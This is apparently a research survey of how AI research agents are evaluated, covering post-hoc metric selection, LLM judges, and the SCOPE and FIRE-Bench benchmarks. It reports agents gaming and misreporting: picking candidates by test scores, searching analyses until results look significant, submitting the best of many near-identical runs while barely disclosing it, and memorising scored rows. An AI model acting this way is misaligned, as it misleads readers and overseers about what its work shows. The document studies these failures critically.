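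Agent Laboratory chose the best-trained candidate 78.5% of the time in the original version and 43.5% in the reversed version. The AI Scientist v2 chose it 82.0% and 31.5% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst-trained candidate in the original version, but chose it 49.0% of the time in the reversed version, where that candidate had the highest test score. Agent Laboratory chose the worst-trained candidate 1% of the time in the original version and 10% in the reversed version.

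Part of this shift is defensible. A careful researcher who saw excellent validation results and a terrible test score would suspect a bug, and might well pass over that candidate. It is much harder to defend choosing a candidate for its high test score when it did worst in training and validation.

The experiment measures how strongly test scores influence the choice, but not how much they inflate the published result. For a rough estimate, suppose five methods are all truly 80% accurate and their errors are independent. On a test set of *n* rows, each measured accuracy varies around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), and the highest of the five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations too high. That is about half a percentage point with the 10,000 test rows the researchers provided and about two points with 500 rows, so a system that quietly tests on a small sample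 increases the inflation. Trying more candidates also increases it, while methods that make the same mistakes inflate the result less.

Developers could prevent this by hiding the test results until the agent has chosen a metric using validation data and can no longer change it. Hiding the results also works when the metric is given in advance.

### Do newer agents do the same?

Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now well out of date. They often did the task badly. In the peeking experiment, 7 of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54%, when guessing gives 50%. Some of the careless choices may therefore reflect weak models. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer agents, but much of the related evidence is not reassuring.

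The closest newer test of post-hoc selection is a statistics paper, *Inference After Coding Agents*. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome. Agents could choose among nine outcomes, such as earnings and debt, each measured at six and twelve months. They could also choose which participants to include and how to set up the regression. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time.

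Choosing an outcome is much like choosing a metric in a machine learning comparison. Independent tests of all 18 outcomes would produce a significant result in only about 60% of trials, so Luna's 98% suggests that it searched over much more than the choice of outcome. The request for something compelling put some pressure on the agents, but they were also told to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. Reporting a significant result therefore wasn't necessarily dishonest, but the p-value, which readers would rely on, was misleading.

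To test whether Luna was choosing its analysis based on the results, Gunsilius and colleagues reran it with the same instructions on random subsamples of the data. Luna chose the original analysis again 10.1% of the time when its p-value was at least as good as before, and about 0.3% of the time when it wasn't. As in the experiment with reversed test scores, they changed the results, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the choice changed.

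Using data from a well-known minimum wage study, Gunsilius and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout.

In machine learning, the best recent evidence comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement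 remained without the selection that the task didn't allow.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which followed agents through two long projects, provides evidence on the other side. Seven of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick or p-hack, but reviewers who went through the code and the raw model outputs found no significant misrepresentation. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are a small sample, and some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early.

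The differences may come partly from the model. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran agents in identical unsupervised loops to write and improve an algorithm for processing recordings of Quran recitation. One frontier agent avoided tricks that wouldn't generalise, even when this made its score worse. Another improved its score as much as it could, partly by memorising the rows it was scored on. Each agent behaved this way in all of its runs. A designer therefore can't assume either honest or dishonest choices from a newer agent.

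### What a finished paper can show

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reader could catch these problems. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. They then used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output) to check each project for the flaw. In one condition the judge was given only the finished paper, and in the other it was also given the logs and code.

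| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor dataset choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With the papers alone, the judge was about as accurate as a coin toss. Adding logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%. It then caught 78% of flawed projects but wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were flawed, it would correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so only about 22% of its flags would be right. That might be enough to decide which papers a person should read closely, but not to deduct marks automatically.

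The figures may also not apply to naturally occurring flaws. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real output, so the researchers planted them by hand. For leakage, they rewrote the code to mix test data into training and edited the logs to match. A planted flaw may leave clearer evidence than a real one. On the other hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, and a current model would probably make better use of the same files.

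A better judge can't recover information that isn't in the paper, though. If a paper reports SWA, the agent may have had a good reason to choose it, may have taken it because it came first in the instructions, or may have computed both metrics and kept the one with the higher score. The paper could read the same in all three cases. It still gives a grader a reasonable basis for judging whether SWA suits the research question and whether the baselines are strong enough, but a very poor one for judging whether the agent chose them honestly.

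When an agent is graded from its paper, the mark depends partly on how it describes its work, and this may even discourage honesty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models and penalised statements that were critical or flagged risks. An agent that admitted to trying four metrics might lose marks for it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found instead that, with three newer agents, a reviewer that saw only the manuscript systematically favoured honest but narrow framings.

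Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. Test designers can get these more easily than journals because they run the agents themselves. But the logs can be incomplete. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, when told to look for a confirming result, one agent planned less explicitly, which leaves a grader less to check the final analysis against. A judge with the files also has to trace each number to the run that produced it, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers they examined appeared somewhere in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

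Rerunning the agent under changed conditions gives stronger evidence than reading anything it wrote, but it can take a lot of computation. Gunsilius and colleagues used up to 640 reruns to check a single analysis. That may be practical when each run fits a few regressions, but not when it takes a day on a graphics processor, as an AIRS-Bench task can. Luo and colleagues reduced the computation by stopping Agent Laboratory as soon as it had picked its datasets, after a pilot study showed that it never changed them later. They would have had to let every run finish if the agent revised its comparison as results came in, as human researchers often do.

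## SCOPE: grading the choice against a published design

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah could show that an agent's choice of metric changed with the order of the options, but they could not show whether the choice was good. Grading a choice requires a standard for what counts as good. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes that standard from published papers. In its test, SCOPE, a language model reads about a paper's research question and method without seeing the experiments, and then plans its own. A judge compares this plan with the paper's experiments, which are the *reference design*, or answer key.

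In SCOPE, the model picks the metrics, baselines and datasets, and each choice gets its own mark. SCOPE is therefore a direct attempt to score what fixed-metric tasks leave out.

### From a method to a marked plan

Liu and colleagues started with more than 5,200 papers from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. They kept 300, favouring those whose code had the most stars and copies on GitHub. For each paper, the model receives a description of the task, a list of related work, a breakdown of the method, and any constraints, such as a memory limit. It must return a plan with six parts: datasets, baselines, metrics, the main experiment, ablation studies (which remove one component of a method at a time to see how much it contributes), and further analyses, for example of running costs.

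In SCOPE, the model commits to a plan that nobody carries out. With no results to look at, it can't choose a metric because the numbers came out well, as the agents in Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated trials could. But SCOPE also can't show whether a model would improve its comparison after a surprising result, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real experimental design involves such revisions.

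The judge is GPT-5.2. It scores each part from 0 to 5, for a total of 30. Shortened, its criteria for baselines and metrics are:

| Score | Baselines | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to a fair comparison, or invented | Fundamentally unsuitable |
| 1 | Key baselines missing, but relevant alternatives | Wrong primary metric, or several secondary ones missing |
| 2 | Some key baselines missing; good matches or alternatives otherwise | Right primary metric; some secondary ones missing |
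| 3 | At most one key baseline missing, and not the main rival | All metrics right, with minor gaps |
| 4 | All key baselines present; the rest mostly match | Every experiment has the same metrics as in the paper |
| 5 | No key baseline missing, and a better comparison than the paper's | A more persuasive choice than the paper's |

A part with a fatal flaw scores zero, however good the rest of it is. The fatal flaws are inventing a dataset or baseline, choosing a metric that makes no sense for the task, and ignoring a stated constraint.

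A baseline is "key" if the paper uses it in the main experiment and in at least two ablations or analyses. A plan can earn a 5 by "replacing a weak GT baseline with a clearly superior one", where GT (ground truth) means the reference design, but only if no key baseline is missing. If the weak baseline is key, a plan that replaces it can get at most a 3. To avoid this cap, a model that spots the weakness has to keep the weak baseline and add the stronger one.

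### The scores

| Model | Datasets | Baselines | Metrics | Total | Total with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.01 | 2.27 | 2.54 | 18.62 | 18.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.18 | 2.15 | 2.45 | 18.22 | 16.77 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.68 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 15.62 | 15.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.76 | 1.94 | 2.01 | 13.92 | 13.76 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.64 | 1.75 | 1.86 | 13.05 | 12.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.85 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 12.65 | 12.66 |
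| Grok-4 | 1.80 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 12.55 | 13.12 |

The average total was 14.81 of 30. No model reached an average of 3 on datasets, baselines or metrics, with or without search. A score of about 2 for baselines means that the typical plan included some of the published baselines but missed some key ones. All seven models now have successors, so the table is a better guide to how the test works than to what current agents can do.

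Web search made no significant difference to the totals of five models, and GPT-5.2's total fell by 1.45 points. Its choices of datasets, baselines and metrics improved slightly, but its planning declined by a larger amount. The rate of fatal flaws in DeepSeek-V3.2's plans rose from 7.67% to 14%. Liu and colleagues suspect that unfiltered search results disrupt a model's reasoning.

SCOPE proposes a remedy called OptED, a workflow that splits the job into stages. The model first chooses only datasets and baselines, listing candidates and recording why it accepts or rejects each one. It then designs the experiments in a separate context and finally assembles the plan. OptED raised GPT-5.2's score to 20.47, the highest in the study, with 12.43 points from planning and 8.04 of a possible 15 from datasets, baselines and metrics. About four fifths of the gain over GPT-5.2 with ordinary search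 was in planning.

Across the models, the planning parts scored 2.78 points higher on average than the choice of datasets, baselines and metrics. Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing these is the bottleneck, but the scoring rules explain at least some of the gap. In the planning parts, the judge treats the names of datasets and baselines as placeholders, so a model that proposes a different 3D indoor dataset from the paper's can lose points for it only under datasets. A model whose choices all differed from the paper's but were equally good could therefore score well on planning and badly on the rest.

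A model can also add analyses to its plan without having to carry them out. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.62 on further analyses, where 4 means matching the paper and 5 means surpassing it. Its analyses may have been better than the published ones, but it may also have scored higher because the human researchers had to carry theirs out.

### Two plans and their answer keys

Liu and colleagues describe a few plans in detail that show how much a mark can depend on the task description and the key. One task is based on the paper that introduced SE-Agent, a method for improving coding agents. The paper reports the share of problems SE-Agent solved in one attempt and in five on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and compares it with two other systems, SWE-Agent and SWE-Search. GPT-5.2 with search scored 24 of 30 on this task, including 4 for baselines and 5 for metrics.

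The model may not have had to work these choices out. Liu and colleagues say the input contains no information about the paper's datasets, baselines or metrics. But the overview of the input that they print for SE-Agent names the dataset and both metrics in its summary of the research, and both baselines in its list of contributions. A model may also have learned about the paper in training. The instructions forbid using such knowledge, but a model can't easily set it aside, and at least one of the papers, on the character animation system Animate-X, has been public since 2024. It isn't clear how many of the 300 tasks have these problems.

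GPT-5.2's plan scored only 3 for datasets, even though it included SWE-bench Verified along with a smaller and a larger version of the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues say the plan left out nothing essential and the additions were well motivated, but differed from the paper's reporting conventions. The same plan scored 5 for metrics, even though it included extra ones.

The other example is SongBloom, a system that generates songs from lyrics. Qwen3-Max scored 9 of 30, with 1 each for datasets, baselines and metrics. It deserved much of this low score. The paper's contribution was a new way to build and train a model, but Qwen3-Max's plan treated SongBloom as a finished product and left out the training. The mark for baselines is harder to defend. The instructions forbade any baseline that first appeared in 2025 or later, yet the reference design includes systems released in 2025, such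 as Suno v4.5 and ACE-Step, so a model that followed the instructions could not have matched it. Qwen3-Max could still have done better, since the input mentioned comparisons with commercial song generators and its plan included none.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.2 graded plans that included its own, so it may have favoured those that resembled them. In the main test, though, it scored Claude 4.5 Sonnet slightly higher than itself. With OptED, GPT-5.2 scored 0.79 points higher than Claude, a margin that a small bias could produce.

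Liu and colleagues checked the judge against a human expert on 60 tasks. The expert scored each plan with the same rubric, and they measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of plans that the expert scored *i* and the judge scored *j*, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Because the formula squares the difference, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

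The judge was least reliable on baselines, where kappa was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for datasets, 0.75 for metrics and 0.80 for ablation studies. It tended to be somewhat stricter than the expert on baselines and datasets. The kappa for baselines is uncertain because there were only 60 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.87.

These figures are probably too high, because Liu and colleagues revised the rubric and the judge's instructions until agreement reached their threshold. A fair check would use plans that played no part in those revisions. The expert also used the same answer key as the judge, and an expert without the key might rank the plans quite differently. The agreement is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.2 applies the rubric much as a person would, but no evidence that good experiments score well on it.

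### Simpler ways to score a match

A designer can avoid much of this by just counting matches. In *AgentExpt*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends baselines and datasets for a research idea, and tested it against the ones papers actually used. They extracted these from 108,825 papers at ten AI conferences between 2015 and 2025. Their main measure is recall, the share of a paper's baselines that appear among the system's top suggestions.

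AgentExpt's top 20 suggestions contained 45% of a paper's baselines on average. The papers used about five baselines each, so roughly two of the twenty suggestions were hits. Scoring by recall needs no LLM judge once the data are in place, but it doesn't penalize the other eighteen suggestions or give credit for a baseline that the paper should have used but didn't.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) scores the design as one step of a whole experiment. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers. In each task, the agent gets a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It then has to design, write and run the experiment and draw a conclusion. The design score is the share of criteria from the paper's own design that the agent meets, as judged by an LLM, o3-mini, which was also one of the models tested.

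The best design score was 20.6%, from an agent using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a now very old model. The same model scored 6.4% in a different agent program, so the score depends heavily on the software around the model. Kon and colleagues also count additions to the paper's design as a type of failure, with a prevalence of 7.62%. In one of their examples, an agent included ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model that wasn't in the paper's design. Some additions are surely pointless, but a good extra baseline would also count as a failure.

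Suppose a paper introduces a method that scores 80 on some task and compares it with baselines A, B, C and D, which score 70, 74, 65 and 68. An agent planning the same study picks A, B and two newer methods, E and F, which would score 82 and 79. The agent's recall is 50%, while an agent that copied the paper's list would get 100%. But the first agent's comparison would show that E beats the new method by two points, whereas in the paper's comparison the new method appears to lead by six.

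The next table applies SCOPE's criteria literally to the same example, assuming that A and B are key baselines and that the rest of the plan is excellent.

| Baselines in the plan | Recall | SCOPE score if C and D are key | SCOPE score if C and D are not key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| A, B, E, F | 50% | 2 | 3 or 5 |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 100% | 5 | 5 |

Whether the second plan gets a 3 or a 5 depends on whether the judge recognises, without running them, that E and F are stronger than C and D. The safest strategy under SCOPE is to propose everything the paper probably used and more, though even that can lose points, as the SE-Agent datasets show.

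### Weak baselines in published research

The example matters only if published papers leave out stronger baselines. Researchers in some fields have rerun the comparisons to check.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending items such as films, all from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, once properly tuned, often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model, and which of the two scored better depended partly on the metric. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study and reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible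 neural ones.

In one case, the winning baseline was to recommend the most popular items to everybody. On a dataset of product reviews, the experimenters held back one item for each user. The baseline included that item in its top five suggestions for 54% of users, compared with 42% for the neural method. The original paper hadn't included this baseline.

That paper's baselines included a standard method that recommends items similar to those a user already likes, but the paper omitted one of the method's usual settings and gave no information on how the researchers had tuned it. After Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned this baseline, it narrowly beat the neural method on the top-five measure on the two other datasets. A plan that only named the baseline would match the reference design and could be just as misleading. Its recall would be the same as if it had also specified careful tuning.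 SCOPE's criteria mention the quality of a baseline's configuration, but a judge has little evidence of that quality when nobody runs the plan.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found something similar in physics. They reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves equations related to fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods do, and judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast but rough machine learning solver with a standard solver running at much higher accuracy, although the standard solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others picked a standard method that was slow for the problem.

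McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the papers' comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. The most-cited of the 76 papers had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times against the stronger baseline. Another paper's method went from 1,000 times faster to 10 times slower.

Selecting popular papers, as Liu and colleagues did, may not do much to avoid weak baselines. Of the ten most-cited papers on McGreivy and Hakim's list, nine had a weak baseline. GitHub stars differ from citations, but both measure how much attention a paper got. McGreivy and Hakim also noticed that papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so a weak baseline may have helped some papers become popular.

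Weak baselines can also last for years once other researchers adopt them. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite Neural Collaborative Filtering, a 2017 method that later papers treated as state of the art. Simple methods beat it on one dataset, and a linear model beat it on another. Li and colleagues calculate a reuse rate, the fraction of baselines in a given year's papers that date from earlier years, and find that it has stayed above 70% in recent years. This figure doesn't show a problem on its own, because researchers can only compare their work with methods that already exist, and the rate would be the same whether those methods were strong or weak.

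For each paper, Liu and colleagues also looked up which baselines other papers had used on the same datasets and took the top 100. From a pool of more than 100,000, this list contained on average 60% of the baselines the paper actually used. Convention seems to explain much of what researchers choose, so an agent could score well by counting which baselines others used, without knowing whether they were good choices. Liu and colleagues warn that relying on AI-generated plans could make experiments more uniform. OptED's instructions include "prioritize community standards", but removing all instructions of this type lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.16 points.

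A reference design can also reflect choices made after the results were known. McGreivy and Hakim found papers that reported running times for some equations but not for others, and three that mentioned a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text. A model in SCOPE has to plan before there are any results, but researchers write up their experiments afterwards. A model might therefore lose marks for proposing a dataset that the researchers had tried but left out of the paper.

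None of this shows how many of SCOPE's 300 answer keys are bad. The two audits cover narrow fields and papers from 2023 or earlier. McGreivy and Hakim trace part of the problem to machine learning researchers' unfamiliarity with numerical methods, a cause that wouldn't apply to most of the papers in SCOPE. Still, a designer who uses published papers as the answer key should check at least a sample of them.

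### Why use published designs anyway

Peer reviewers who know the field accepted these designs, and an agent that matches none of a paper's choices is more likely to have chosen badly than to have found better options. Qwen3-Max's plan for SongBloom is an example. Conventional choices also help readers, who can't compare results across papers that share no datasets or baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues complain about too much variety as well as weak baselines. They counted more than 20 public datasets in the papers they examined, and most of the datasets appeared in only one or two papers.

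Unlike recall, SCOPE's criteria also leave some room for plans that improve on the paper. Li and colleagues call past usage "supportive evidence rather than normative judgments" and recommend letting users explore less common choices.

Errors in a key matter more when the models are better. A weak model usually misses a baseline because of a gap in its knowledge, and even a flawed key is enough to detect that. A model with more knowledge of the field than the paper's researchers had will more often depart from the key for a good reason, and lose points for it. SCOPE is therefore probably better at identifying poor plans than at ranking good ones, which makes it less useful as models improve.

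Designers could take the answer key from an audit instead of from the original paper. For example, they could give a model one of the 2018 recommender methods and check whether it proposes the tuned simple methods that later turned out to be stronger. But few audits exist, and a current model may well have been trained on them. Audits also take a lot of expertise. McGreivy and Hakim say that even people with years of experience developing algorithms for solving equations can find it hard to predict which one will do best on a given equation.

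They themselves propose taking the choice away from researchers for some problems. They suggest that funders pay specialists in a field to set challenge problems with clear metrics and either a standard baseline or none, which would amount to a fixed-metric task. For other research, they recommend registered reports, in which reviewers approve a plan before the experiments begin and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Those reviewers also grade a plan that nobody has carried out, but they have to judge it on its merits because there is no finished paper to compare it with.

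## FIRE-Bench: leaving the experiment open and scoring the conclusion

Someone who grades an experimental plan without running it has to guess whether it would have worked. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, ICML 2026) grades the conclusion instead of the design. Agents get a research question from a published study, design and run experiments, and write a conclusion, which is scored on how well it agrees with the study's findings. An agent that reaches the same conclusion by a different route should not lose marks, whereas SCOPE can deduct marks for departing from the published design.

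The 30 main tasks come from papers about how language models behave, for example whether they can correct their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues chose papers that report specific findings and whose experiments use public data and take less than a day on modest hardware.

### One level above the experiment

To turn a paper into a task, GPT-5 Pro breaks it into a *research-problem tree*. The root is the paper's broadest question, the branches are narrower questions, and each leaf is a complete experiment whose result appears in a particular figure or table.

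Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether language models can use information wherever it appears in a long text. One path through the tree for this paper looks roughly like this:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Root | Do language models use information equally well anywhere in a long text? |
| Intermediate question | How does performance vary with the position of the relevant information? |
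| Leaf | Give six models 10, 20 or 30 documents, one of which contains the answer to a question. Move that document through the positions and measure accuracy. |
| Finding | Accuracy follows a U-shaped curve: high when the document is near the beginning or end, low when it is in the middle. |

The designers pick a leaf that reports one of the paper's main results, then give the agent the question one level above it. An agent given the leaf would only have to carry out somebody else's experiment. The root is too broad, since it leads to several experiments with different findings, and an agent could answer it well without reaching the finding in the answer key.

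### What the agent inherits

The agent also receives the datasets and evaluation criteria from the leaf. The instructions for the self-correction task show how much this settles.

| Choice | Made by |
|---|---|
| Research question | Designers |
| Models to study | Designers (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o) |
| Datasets | Designers (three sets of questions) |
| Metric | Designers (exact-match accuracy) |
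| Conditions to compare, including the baseline | Agent |
| Prompts and sample size | Agent, within 300 calls per model |
| Analysis and conclusion | Agent |

FIRE-Bench is therefore only partly an open-choice task. The agent chooses its baselines, but these are control conditions, such as a model's accuracy before it is asked to check its answers, rather than older methods that a new one must beat. The benchmark doesn't score this choice directly, so a bad control lowers the agent's score only if it leads to a conclusion that differs from the published one.

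The designers have a good reason to fix the models and data, since a finding may hold only for the ones the researchers tested. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, found that most current models are less prone to losing information in the middle of a long input. An agent that tested one of these models might correctly report that position has little effect and get a low score. Giving agents more choice therefore makes the published finding a less reliable answer key.

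### Scoring the claims

GPT-5.2 splits both the agent's conclusion and the published finding into short claims and decides which ones match. The score then uses the same quantities as the fraud example:

Precision = agent's claims that match / all of the agent's claims

Recall = published claims that the agent recovered / all published claims

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose the U-shaped curve is split into three claims: accuracy is high at the beginning, low in the middle, and recovers at the end. An agent that reports only the first two has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80. If it also reports two true observations that the paper doesn't mention, its precision falls to 1/2 and its F1 to 0.57.

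Humans checked only how well the software splits conclusions into claims. A person and the software each split a sample of conclusions, and annotators compared the two lists, which gave an F1 of 0.89 (precision 0.95, recall 0.86). This score does not measure how well GPT-5.2 decides whether an agent's claim matches a published one, which is arguably the harder step.

Even splitting a conclusion into claims can lose something important. In a published example from the *Lost in the Middle* task, an agent reported that accuracy was best when key content came early, worst when it came in the middle and slightly better again when it came at the end. The person listed all three claims. The software replaced the third, which is needed to make the curve U-shaped, with a recommendation to put key content at the beginning. The annotators still counted this as a match and gave the example a perfect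 1.0.

### Low and unstable scores

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times per task, mostly in August 2025.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

The averages hide large differences between runs. On a task about whether models can tell when they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1. With three runs, that almost certainly means two perfect scores and a zero. More runs would give steadier averages and needn't be expensive, since even Claude Code cost less than a dollar per task.

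The scores seem to depend on experimental design. Wang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty partly by how carefully an experimenter has to rule out other explanations. Averaging their published results gives Claude Code a score of about 68 on the seven easy tasks and 28 on the eleven hard ones. The hard tasks also need more complicated analysis, so design may not account for the whole gap.

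These models are old, but newer ones have also struggled with this kind of test. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents the questions behind three recent papers and counted how many of each paper's roughly ten findings the agents recovered. The AI Scientist v2, which Luo and colleagues had studied with earlier models, recovered 14.4% to 20.6% with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A multi-agent version of Codex recovered 15.4%. Du and Chung's own system, Station, in which six agents pursue separate directions, recovered 62.7%. These figures measure only recall, so they aren't comparable with the F1 scores. As in EXP-Bench, the software around the models made a large difference.

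Station did worst, at 41.9%, on a task about how neural networks represent information over time. Its agents often worked on improving the networks' memory performance, a measurable target, and neglected the explanations that the source paper was about. Agents that choose what to measure may favour whatever is easy to measure.

### Different designs that count as errors

Wang and colleagues also looked for where each run went wrong. A language model compared the agent's logs with the source paper and proposed a cause for each error, and the researchers then reviewed its proposals. According to *FIRE-Bench*'s website, 73.6% of errors came from planning, 17.8% from analysis and drawing conclusions, 5.6% from running the experiments and 3.0% from the code.

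The planning figure is hard to interpret because one type of planning error, "method deviation", includes both leaving out an essential control and simply using a different experimental design. FIRE-Bench therefore uses the published design as an answer key when explaining errors, even though the design plays no part in the score.

Because an agent could lose marks for a sound conclusion that wasn't in the original paper, FIRE-Bench sorted the unmatched claims into four types to see how often this happened.

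| Agent | Contradicts the paper | Unrelated | Too general | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 42.0% | 47.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 66.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 70.9% | 14.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 65.5% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

Nearly half of Claude Code's claims failed to match, so crediting every plausible alternative would raise its precision by only about five percentage points. Du and Chung offer some evidence that agents' departures are rarely valuable. A researcher who co-wrote one of their source papers rated 24 research proposals that didn't overlap with its findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The researcher may have undervalued questions outside the paper's scope, but described many proposals as too focused on minor details.

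The share of sound alternatives could still be higher than the table suggests, because a reasonable experiment can produce a claim that contradicts the paper. One task asks whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The source study found that it did so more often for White patients. Wang and colleagues write that no agent set up the necessary control of removing all signs of race from the patient descriptions before adding a racial label.

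Yet FIRE-Bench reprints a final report in which an agent says it made five versions of 100 patient descriptions, differing only in the racial label, and found no significant differences. The design looks sensible, but the agent could read only 182 of the 500 responses, so it had weak grounds for ruling out bias. A human reviewer could give credit for the control and call the result inconclusive, whereas claim matching records only that the conclusion disagrees with the original paper.

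The agent probably deserved to lose marks for another result that contradicted the answer key. On the self-correction task, it reported that two rounds of review raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 30 school maths problems from 63% to 97%. The source study had found that models can't reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. GPT-4o's starting score was 20 points below the older GPT-3.5-turbo's, which suggests that something was wrong with the baseline. Perhaps the agent's code failed to recognise correct answers in the first round. The source study attributes earlier reports of successful self-correction to weak initial prompts. But it tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama models, not GPT-4o, so a real improvement is still possible.

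### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A correct conclusion can also rest on weak evidence. The agent that reported a slight recovery at the end of the text had measured 45.1% accuracy when the relevant document was among the last five and 42.7% when it was among the middle five. The difference wasn't significant by the agent's own test, and a difference of that size would have needed more than three times as many prompts to reach the usual threshold. If the software had kept the claim, the agent could have earned credit for matching a finding that the original researchers had supported with better evidence.

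Some questions also hint at the answer. One is whether adding more AI-generated detail to simulated people "systematically" makes simulations of a population less accurate. The source paper found that it does, and the agents averaged between 58.6 and 88.6 on this task. Even with a hint, two of the four agents scored zero in every run on the question about race and medical costs.

A bigger concern, as in SCOPE, is that models may have memorized the source paper during training. Wang and colleagues compared scores on papers from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates their training data end. The number of tasks is in brackets.

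| Difficulty | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Agents scored higher on older papers in three of the six comparisons and on newer papers in the other three. This is evidence against a large effect, but each cell has only one to eight tasks, so a moderate effect is still possible, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The check covers only the two OpenHands agents, not the higher-scoring Codex and Claude Code. The agents could also have looked up the papers online, although the researchers read the logs and found no sign of it. All 30 papers probably predate the cutoff for models trained in 2026, so nobody could repeat the comparison with those models on these tasks.

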